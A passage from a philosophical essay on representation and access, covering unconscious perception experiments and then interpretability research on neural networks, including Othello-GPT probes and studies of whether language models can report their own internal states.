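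If observers had been perceiving the tilt unconsciously, they could have identified it above chance while betting on the two intervals equally often. Peters and Lau instead found that as soon as observers could identify the tilt above chance, they could also bet above chance. When they identified 75% of the tilts correctly, they bet on the interval with the patch about 69% of the time. This gap does not show that they lacked awareness. Even an ideal observer would bet less accurately than it identified tilts, because a bet requires comparing two noisy intervals instead of judging one.

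This is good evidence against unconscious discrimination in that task, but it doesn't rule it out elsewhere. An observer might also have bet correctly because she noticed that a patch was present, without being conscious of its tilt. Peters and Lau reply that their observers did not simply bet on the interval with the patch, since they avoided betting on answers they had got wrong. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* later tested whether volunteers could say in which direction one line was displaced from another without being aware of the displacement. It found indications that they could when the lines appeared for 1.15 milliseconds or less, but no conclusive evidence.

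Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, use response times to defend unconscious processing. They showed people a masked stimulus, called a prime, before the stimulus that required a response. Primes that people rated as visible affected both fast and slow responses. Primes rated as invisible affected only fast responses, yet people could still identify these primes better than chance. Micher and colleagues conclude that unconscious processing can help people identify a stimulus, so better-than-chance identification does not prove that they are conscious of it.

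In *New methods, old questions*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) object that the "invisible" primes may have produced a weaker signal, whose effects fade before people make the slower responses. They also discuss a recent study in which people distinguished emotional expressions on masked faces even when, according to a model, they were probably unaware of the faces. The model's estimates are uncertain, though, because the study included few trials in which people were aware of the faces. In their review, they find evidence that people's reports of awareness sometimes lag behind their ability to discriminate, sometimes precede it and sometimes coincide with it. For now, neither a person's denial that she saw something nor her success in identifying it is a reliable measure of consciousness by itself.

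### Posting a card

In 1991, Melvyn Goodale and colleagues described a patient, D.F., who could not report the orientation of a slot but turned a card to the right angle when she posted it through. Presumably she could not use the slot's orientation in general reasoning either, or she could have worked out what to say. It is harder to establish whether she was conscious of the orientation, because the main evidence that she was not is her inability to report it.

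D.F. is a better case for Bermúdez than the forced-choice experiments are. Her hand turns because she is trying to post a card, not whenever light from the slot reaches her eyes. The visual state therefore works with an intention to guide the movement, which can fail if the state misrepresents the slot's angle. Phillips's objection may not apply here, because he limits his claim to deliberate discrimination and excludes the automatic control of movement.

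If we describe D.F.'s state as mere sensitivity to orientation because a machine could also turn a card to match a slot, we also need a reason to credit a healthy person with a representation when she posts a card without thinking about the angle. She could report the angle if we asked, but that ability does not seem to explain how she gets the card through.

### Gratings that nobody sees

Adaptation experiments give more direct evidence about early vision. In the tilt after-effect, looking for a while at lines that lean slightly to the left makes vertical lines seem to lean to the right. A simple model explains this with two groups of cells in the visual cortex, one that responds most to left-leaning lines and one that responds most to right-leaning lines. A vertical line normally produces a response of 50 in each group. Prolonged exposure to left-leaning lines weakens the first group's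 response, so a vertical line now produces 40 in the first and 50 in the second. A later stage that estimates tilt from the balance between the groups then wrongly registers a lean to the right.

Sheng He and Donald MacLeod produced this effect in 2001 with gratings too fine to see. *Tilt after-effect from invisible patterns*, a summary by thomasr (2002), reports that people could not distinguish these gratings from a uniform grey field. Yet the gratings changed the apparent tilt of visible lines shown afterwards, depending on the angle between the two. The researchers inferred that orientation-selective cells had responded to the invisible lines, and that such a response is not enough for awareness. *Imperceptibly rapid contrast modulations processed in cortex* (Falconbridge, Ware and MacLeod, 2010) also reports after-effects from patterns made invisible by rapidly reversing their contrast.

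Crowding is another way to hide an orientation. If a grating lies away from the centre of gaze and similar gratings closely surround it, a person can see stripes but may be unable to tell which way they run. Earlier researchers had found that a crowded grating reduced people's sensitivity to faint gratings of the same orientation as much as an uncrowded one did. They concluded that crowding happens at a later stage than this adaptation.

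Blake, Tadin and colleagues (2006), in *Strength of early visual adaptation depends on visual awareness*, found a flaw in this inference. The earlier experiments had used high-contrast gratings, which produce about as much adaptation as a grating can, so crowding could weaken the early signal without noticeably reducing adaptation. Blake and colleagues also found no effect of crowding on adaptation at high contrast. At lower contrasts, crowding weakened adaptation substantially, and more so where it interfered more with people's judgements of orientation.

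Blake and colleagues obtained a similar result with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and only one of them is visible at a time. Suppressing an image had about the same effect on adaptation as halving its contrast. An image therefore affects early vision less when a person can't see it, but it still has an effect. This undermines the claim that awareness makes no difference to early vision, but is consistent with the claim that early vision registers orientations of which people are unaware.

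People lack report access, reasoning access and awareness of the lines in the fine gratings. In crowding, they lack all three for the orientation, though they may be aware that a grating is present. Some of Blake's observers could still work out the orientation from the overall texture of the display. Adaptation alone does not show that the early state represents an orientation, because a spring also becomes weaker with use. The tilt after-effect is stronger evidence, because a later stage goes wrong by relying on the balance between cells as a sign of tilt, which is evidence of downstream use. Knoll could still describe the later stage as sorting patterns of activity without representing lines, and the experiment gives no reason to reject that description.

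### Unaccessed and inaccessible states

It matters whether a state is merely unaccessed, meaning that a person fails to access it on some occasion, or inaccessible, meaning that they could not access it on any. Most of the experiments concern unaccessed information, since someone could report it if the stimulus were changed or their visual system were healthy.

| Information that the person cannot report | What would let someone report it |
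|---|---|
| The direction of a line in GY's blind field | Showing the line in his good field |
| The angle of D.F.'s slot | A visual system without her injury |
| The tilt of a masked patch | Removing the masks |
| The direction of a grating too fine to see | Making the stripes wider |
| The direction of a crowded grating | Removing its neighbours |
| A zero-crossing in one channel | Nothing known |

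This table is about information, however, and a person may be able to report the information a state carries without being able to introspect the state itself. Removing a crowded grating's neighbours lets a person see which way it runs, but perhaps only because a later stage now registers the direction too. She may be no more able to introspect the cells in V1 than before. Similarly, someone shown a photograph blurred so that only coarse edges remain could report edges at roughly the scale of one of Marr's channels. But, like the observers who traced edges in photographs, she would be reporting what she sees, not the state of that channel.

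The adaptation experiments are therefore more relevant to zero-crossings than the others, because they reveal a state in early vision that may stay inaccessible even when the person sees the grating. But researchers infer that state from its effect on something she can report, the tilt of the next set of lines. Nobody has compared accessible zero-crossings with inaccessible ones, because no zero-crossings are accessible.

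### Which requirements are under strain?

The case of D.F. is hardest to reconcile with the view that a state has content only if the person actually reports it. Someone who holds this view must say either that nothing in D.F. represents the angle of the slot while she posts the card, or that a representation appears only when a person becomes able to talk about the angle. The view that content must be accessible to general reasoning has the same problem. Both views are consistent, but they separate content from the successful actions it usually helps to explain.

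Searle's requirement is much safer because it only demands access in principle, which no experiment on what people fail to notice can rule out. He can say that injury blocks D.F.'s access, and that the cells that respond to an invisible grating could contribute to a conscious experience of a wider grating, although zero-crossings also contribute to conscious experiences.

Evans gave blindsight as an example of information without experience, but it would not be one if Phillips is right. GY might even be a counterexample to Evans's condition, since he would be conscious of an arrow whose direction he cannot use in the reversed task. But GY could be conscious of the arrow's presence and not of its direction, in which case Evans's condition would survive.

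Stich's account of belief fits the data well. GY does not believe that a particular line is vertical, though he may believe that he generally guesses well, which would explain his bets. The data also pose little problem for McDowell's view. D.F. is a whole person dealing competently with her surroundings, so McDowell could accept that she is visually informed of the slot's angle and still deny that any part of her visual system is.

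## How can one tell that a learned component of an AI system represents something?

Researchers can record every internal state of an artificial neural network and change any of them while the network runs. Vision scientists can't do this with a person, so they had to infer the effect of an invisible grating from the apparent tilt of the lines shown next. With a network, researchers can test directly whether a component carries some information, whether the rest of the system uses that information, and whether the component can be wrong. If a component passes these tests, there is good reason to think it represents something, whether or not the system can report it. The tests are less reliable for determining exactly what it represents.

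### Features that nobody specified

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain how training works using an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that scores mortgage applicants for a bank. The program has ten layers of small units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, counts some more heavily than others, applies a mathematical function and sends the result on. The strength of each connection is called its weight. The last layer produces a credit score between 1 and 1000.

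The programmers start with millions of old cases, each containing a long list of facts about a person and the score that a human assessor gave her. They run a case through the network and measure how far its output is from the assessor's score. A procedure then calculates which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error, and makes them. Suppose a connection multiplies an input of 4 by a weight of 0.5, contributing 2 when 3 would have been better. Raising the weight to 0.6 gives 2.4, which is closer. Over many rounds, the network's scores move closer to the assessors'.

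Programmers choose the training data and the measure of error, but they don't decide what a unit in the fifth layer should respond to. In Cappelen and Dever's story, an applicant called Lucie points to the number 13,483 in the output of a middle unit and asks what it means. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself. The bank may be right about that unit, but training could also have produced a component that varies with something recognisable, such as whether a person pays her debts on time, because this helped to reduce the error. Someone would have to discover such a component, because the programmers didn't specify it.

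### What a probe establishes

Researchers often look for such components with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a model's internal activations (the numbers its units produce). Suppose they want to know if a language model registers whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They record the activations for many sentences, label each sentence, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

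If the probe succeeds on the new sentences, the activations carry information about the subject's number. We can measure this as the amount by which the activations *h* reduce uncertainty about the property *Z*:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

If half the sentences have singular subjects, the initial uncertainty *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time for both singular and plural subjects leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about grammatical number.

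A successful probe shows that an outside observer can recover a variable from the system's activations. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) points out that it need not show that the system's own processing uses the variable. An observer can likewise recover a tree's age from its rings, though the tree does nothing with them. Success with a very flexible probe is even weaker evidence. Activations usually preserve most of the input, so the probe might itself work out whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from information that the model has merely passed along. To check for this, researchers sometimes give the words arbitrary labels and train the same kind of probe on those. If it still succeeds on the training words, it can memorise answers, and its success on the real labels is weaker evidence.

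### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that it seems natural to explain how language models perform their tasks by saying that they represent properties of words and sentences. To test such explanations, Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

1. The pattern carries information about the property.
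2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. The pattern can misrepresent the property.

Harding takes these criteria from existing philosophical theories and treats them as building blocks for such theories, not as a strict definition.

Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal state and observes how the system's behaviour changes. To be evidence that the system uses some information, erasing that information has to make the output worse in the way its loss would predict. Suppose a model continuing the phrase "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about the subject's number, erasing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. If the model instead favours "was" over "were" by 99% to 1%, its output has changed, but it still distinguishes singular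 from plural.

Erasing one piece of information without damaging others is difficult, because the same activations may carry many. An attempt to erase the subject's number might also damage information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and the output would get worse for that reason. Harding's solution is to train probes for other properties and check that the intervention hardly affects their results. One common erasure method removes whatever a linear probe (one that only takes weighted sums of the activations) can detect, trains a new linear probe on what remains, and repeats this until such probes fail. But a non-linear probe may still succeed afterwards, and the method can also damage information about other properties.

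To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with a mistake the system makes. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and she suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. She can alter the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, its original state misrepresented the word. If the correction makes no difference, she should look for another explanation.

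This gives a clear meaning to the claim that an internal state is wrong, but only relative to a task, which Harding stipulates. Egan could therefore say that our interests still determine what counts as an error. One reply is that training supplies its own standard, because it adjusted the weights to reduce a particular measure of error. However, many models are trained in several stages with different measures, so even this history may not single out one task.

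Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. His list does not mention misrepresentation, and he denies that a representation has to help the system succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. Yetman adds that representations need not be accessible to the system that uses them. His account and Harding's both require downstream use but not access by a subject.

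### Content from a place in an algorithm

A component's place in a larger process can help show what it represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task in which a child or a network is given two pairs of pictures and must determine whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces, because the pictures in each pair are the same. A diamond and a square also match a smiling face and a frowning face, because the pictures in each pair differ.

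A simple algorithm for this checks whether the first two pictures are the same, whether the second two are the same, and whether those answers agree. Let *B* be the result of the second check, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". We can naturally say that *B* represents whether the two faces match, because the faces determine its value and the final answer depends on that value. If someone sets *B* to 0 when both faces are smiling, the final answer will be wrong.

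A network implements this algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's variables in a way that also preserves the effects of interventions. If *L* is the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network, then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In words, we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate and then change the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call this relation causal abstraction. The part of the network that corresponds to *B* can then inherit *B*'s content.

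In trained networks, often no unit or group of units corresponds to *B*. Geiger and others found this when they examined networks that had learned the task with the pictures, but the algorithm appeared once they rotated the coordinates in which they described a layer's activations. A small invented example shows why this can help. Suppose two units have activations

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b,$$

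where *a* and *b* are the variables that the rest of the network uses. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. A researcher who wants to raise *a* to 5 must change them to 6 and 4. If she changes only the first unit, to 6, she gets *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, which disturbs both variables. Neither unit by itself is the vehicle of *a*. The vehicle is a direction in the space of their joint activity.

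If we allow more complicated changes of coordinates, however, we can find almost anything. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that, under modest conditions and with no restriction on the mapping, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Searle made a similar argument against computational theories of the mind in 1992. So the existence of a mapping isn't enough to justify attributing the algorithm's contents to a network.

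One response is to allow only linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation, but they say that not every implementation explains much. A useful mapping should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child uses the three comparisons and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, *B* represented at most the sameness of certain pictures, not sameness in general.

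### A network that learned a board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the best-known tests of this kind. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4" with a legal move. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

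After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. This version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, but a non-linear probe did much better. The last row of the table comes from a later study, which described the squares differently.

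| Probe | Network | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | Untrained | 26.7% |
| Linear: black, white or empty | Trained | 20.4% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | Untrained | 25.4% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | Trained | 1.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | Trained | 0.4% |

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe read a different colour on one square. They repeated the change in successive layers because later layers would otherwise restore information from the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it, across 1,000 test positions.

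Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of the squares.

The old labels made this hard to find because a linear probe can't work out whether a disc is black or white from only whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. The probe would compute some sum *pm* + *qt* + *r*, which would have to be positive for black and negative for white. But the sum's values in the two black cases add up to 2*r*, and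 so do its values in the two white cases, so 2*r* would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

The new labels also made interventions easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an intervention. They also found that the network encodes which discs have just changed colour, and that altering this information affects its predictions.

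The board representation explains only part of how the network predicts legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. The network still used its board representation near the end of the game, since editing it then left an average of only 0.11 errors.

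Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. They report accuracies of up to 99% in recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network. These findings are evidence about what information the models contain, but they do not by themselves show how each model uses it.

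### Bermúdez's conditions, one at a time

Bermúdez's condition on behaviour requires that no simpler mechanistic explanation will do. No simple law connects the last move with the next legal ones, since those depend on the whole board, and the missing C5 games show that the network has not just memorised its training data. One could still calculate every prediction from the weights without mentioning a board, but the explanation in terms of the board also predicts what the network will do after an edit, even when no legal game could produce the edited board. Correlations between lists of moves and replies don't cover such a board, because no list of moves leads to it. This is a good reason to think the condition is met.

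The integration requirement is harder for Othello-GPT to meet. The internal state that registers each square interacts with states that register other squares and recent captures. But Bermúdez also requires interaction with the creature's motivations, and nothing in Othello-GPT plausibly counts as a desire, since Li and colleagues did not even train it to win. A zero-crossing at least contributes to later states that clearly have content, but Othello-GPT has no such states. Crediting it with content therefore means accepting integration with other parts of the network as enough, and then finding another way to exclude simple mechanisms.

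The board state meets the structure condition fairly well. Researchers can change one square without changing the others, and the model's predictions change to fit the new combination. However, Nanda and colleagues' probe learns separate directions for each square. The directions for "mine at E6" and "mine at C3" might have no part in common, just as two cells that respond to vertical lines in different places might not. The vehicle clearly has parts for different squares, but it is less clear that it has a part for *mine*.

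The interventions change the network's board state so that it no longer matches the moves actually played, and the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board. We would expect this of a state that can misrepresent. A more direct test would use the network's own mistakes. A researcher could find an illegal prediction, check whether the network had got a square wrong, and see whether correcting that square corrected the prediction. She would also need a standard of error. Training provides one for predictions, which should be legal moves, but it never rewarded the network for getting the board right. A wrong square is an error only because it tends to produce wrong predictions, much as an error in early vision matters because of its effect on the animal.

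So the board state meets three of the four conditions about as well as a zero-crossing does, or better, and has stronger experimental support. It meets the fourth, integration, less well because Othello-GPT has no desires that its states could help satisfy.

### Edges and curves

Some image-recognition networks are closer to early vision. In the row of eight pixels, the second difference at a pixel is the sum of three neighbouring intensities with weights of 1, −2 and 1. A unit with those weights would compute the second difference exactly, and training often produces units that respond to edges in a broadly similar way. Many of these networks also apply the same weights at every position in the image, so a vertical edge has the same kind of effect on the next layer wherever it occurs. The structure condition requires this consistency, which is hard to establish in the brain.

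Later layers can contain curve detectors, units that respond when short edges lie along an arc. A researcher can present curves at many angles to such a unit, remove it, or activate it when no curve is present. If the network's classifications change accordingly, the network uses the information the unit carries. But these tests don't establish whether the unit represents a curved line in the image or the curved boundary of an object. The same question arose for zero-crossings, and even complete access to the mechanism doesn't settle it.

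### What history and environment add

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism about AI content, the view that what a system's states represent depends partly on its history and surroundings. On their account, SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history, which includes the human assessments used in training. The same initial program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliations if it had been trained on other data. Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings, so they try to remove the features that apply only to us.

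If a second network had the same weights as Othello-GPT but had been trained on records of two gardeners planting 64 plots under rules that match Othello's, probes and interventions would give the same results for both. An externalist can say that Othello-GPT represents discs and the second network represents plants, because their training data came from different activities. Burge's argument about shadows and cracks has the same form.

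It is less obvious what Othello-GPT's own history connects it to. A program generated the 20 million games, so nobody placed a disc on a board. The network's states might still be about positions in the game, since someone playing chess in her head can think about positions without any pieces. Or they might be only about lists of moves, which were all the network received. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

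Accidental duplicates are also a problem for externalism. If a file of random numbers happened to match SmartCredit's weights, a program using it would give Lucie the same score of 550. Because those weights had no training history, a strict externalist would have to deny that the score was about her credit. The same problem arises with Swampman, and the answer depends on whether we attribute content to explain what a system does now or how it came to do it.

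### How far to trust a label

A label such as "the black-disc feature" or "the noun feature" is a hypothesis about what a component represents, though this is easy to forget. Such a label can be partly right. In Othello-GPT, "black" and "white" were good enough for successful interventions, but "mine" and "yours" fitted the network better and revealed a much simpler structure. The two descriptions are interchangeable once we know whose turn it is, so a high score for one does not rule out the other.

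A label can also fit only the examples a researcher used to find the component. Geiger and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as the methods for finding components become more powerful. They cite work by Huang and others from 2025 that offers a check. If researchers have identified the components a model uses to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, they can present the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira and see whether the same components take on the right values. Huang and others found that components identified using only linear mappings helped predict how the model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task.

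Even an accurate label can suggest abilities that nobody has tested. Wu argues that someone who accepts Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello experiment is evidence that language models build models of the world still doesn't know whether the system could learn another world. For example, two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, and answer every question about the map identically. Suppose both then receive reports about the fifteen possible connections between six places somewhere else. One makes a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one. Testing how they use the first map would not have revealed this difference.

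## Which of its own internal states can a language model report?

Language models readily answer questions about themselves, and researchers can check the answers against the models' activations. These checks show that models can report some of the concepts their internal states represent, but they can be wrong about how they reached an answer, and they detect only some of the changes researchers make inside them.

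### Two ways to add

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds two numbers. The researchers found two internal pathways that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, if the first pathway puts the sum from 88 to 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. Neither pathway has to carry anything. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

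A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers traced pathways among substitute components, called features, which they trained to reproduce what certain parts of the model do. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and mapped these contributions in a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes a substitute for parts of the model, it is a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening on the model itself.

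This case concerns report access to a process. The model can report the sum but misdescribes how it computed it, probably because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded it for getting sums right and for predicting text that contains many explanations of addition, most of which mention carrying. Neither reward required the model's explanation to match its computation.

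### When a correct report is only a good guess

If the model had added by carrying, it would presumably have given the same explanation, which would have been true but would still have come from training text. Similarly, a model that says it processes text in layers is right, but it may have learned this from articles about language models. Ellen Hildreth is in the same position when she says that her visual system contains zero-crossings.

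Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that we can't distinguish introspection from confabulation (making up an account without realising it) through conversation alone. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the model's internal state while keeping the text of the conversation the same. A report based on the state should then change to match it, while a report based only on the text and the model's training should stay the same.

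Such an experiment must include some trials with no change, to show how often the model reports a change when there is none. The experimenter should choose the change at random, so that the model can't guess it from the question. The model must also be unable to infer the answer from its own earlier output. If a change makes it write about volcanoes, it might infer from the repeated mentions that someone has interfered, as any reader of the conversation could.

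### Injecting a concept

In experiments he first reported in 2025, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations. One way to get such a pattern is to record the model's activations when someone asks it about volcanoes, then subtract its average activations for a hundred other subjects. The experimenter tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought, adds the pattern, and asks whether it notices anything.

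Some models noticed the concept and named it correctly, but not reliably. Knowledge Atlas' *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a summary of the work, gives a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 when the pattern was injected at the best strength and layer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned in post-training.

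The absence of false positives matters more than the low detection rate. A model that was only repeating talk of implanted thoughts would sometimes report one when there was none. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, it will give 20 positive reports, all correct, and 180 negative ones, 80 of them wrong. A positive report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a negative report is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

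Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what it was. They tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

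Correct answers therefore also need a baseline. If an experimenter chooses at random from 50 concepts that include *apple*, a model that always says "apple" is right in 2% of trials. A model that detects an anomaly but can't identify it has only partial report access, rather like the patient SL, who often reported awareness on tasks where she was guessing.

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell what they intended to say. He inserted a word the model had not chosen into its answer, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model tended to say no, but was more likely to say yes if he had injected the matching concept into its earlier activations. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. This is evidence of report access to a past state, although it also shows that a researcher can fool the model about its intentions.

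Training can improve such reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts. It then correctly reported *volcano*, which had not been among its training examples, so it must have learned more than a list of patterns and names. A model's failure to report a state therefore doesn't show that the state is inaccessible to it, since a little training might enable the model to report it.

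### Finding what a model is poised to say

Injection experiments start from a state and test whether the model can report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the states that dispose a model to say particular words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns this list into a score for each token the model could produce next. One can find out what an earlier state of the residual stream disposes the model to say by calculating how a tiny change to that state would alter the final state, both at that token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.

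A Jacobian for one prompt mixes a general disposition with the peculiarities of that prompt. If someone has asked whether spiders have eight legs, a push towards *spider* might make the model more likely to say "yes". Gurnee and colleagues removed most such effects by averaging over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

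Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final state at the same token or a later one. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the state in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. States that combine only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what they call the J-space.

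For example, when the model processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens picked out *spider* in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test report access, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The J-lens showed *soccer*, and the model said "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for *soccer* with the one for *rugby*, it said "Rugby". This is not very surprising, since they had chosen these directions for their effect on words. In a harder test, they split each concept's ordinary activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and this effect disappeared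 when they also held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

They also repeated the injection experiment. When they added the direction for *lightning* while the model read the user's message, the model later reported detecting lightning. It did not write the word before it had to name the thought, so it was not getting the answer from its own output.

One detail of this experiment makes confabulation harder to identify. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, but had not injected one, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown *elephant* while the model was reading the question. An experimenter would score "elephant" as a false report, but it may have been a true report of a state the researchers had not injected. The same may be true of some of the "apple" answers in other experiments. To test this, a researcher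 would have to remove the *apple* state and see whether the answer changed.

A model can also be poised to say something and never say it. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The J-lens then strongly showed the word "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. So a model's failure to mention a state is poor evidence that it can't report that state.

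### The same states in reasoning

The definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that a model reasons with the states the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does, using the example of the web-spinning animal. When they replaced *spider* with *ant*, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 factual questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

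The model apparently uses *spider* before it has worked out the number of legs. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If swapping spiders for ants simply swapped the answers, because the direction for *spider* contained a little of the direction for *8*, both swaps should work at the same depth.

The model can also use a single state for several purposes. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps with various subjects, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the J-lens had detected only weakly. These experiments measure reasoning access directly, without relying on the model's self-reports.

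They may also help explain the addition case. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The model could presumably report these intermediate results, but the process that turned 4 and 17 into 21 might still be as hard for it to report as Haiku's two pathways. This is only a suggestion, since the two studies used different models, but it fits the idea that a model can report results more easily than the processes that produce them.

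### What stays outside

Much of what a model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped *Spanish* for *French* while it read various questions about the passage.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
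| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

To continue in Spanish, the model must have had information about the language that the swap did not affect. So it seems to have had at least two states carrying this information, one it used to answer questions and another it used to write. Vision science has no such comparison for zero-crossings.

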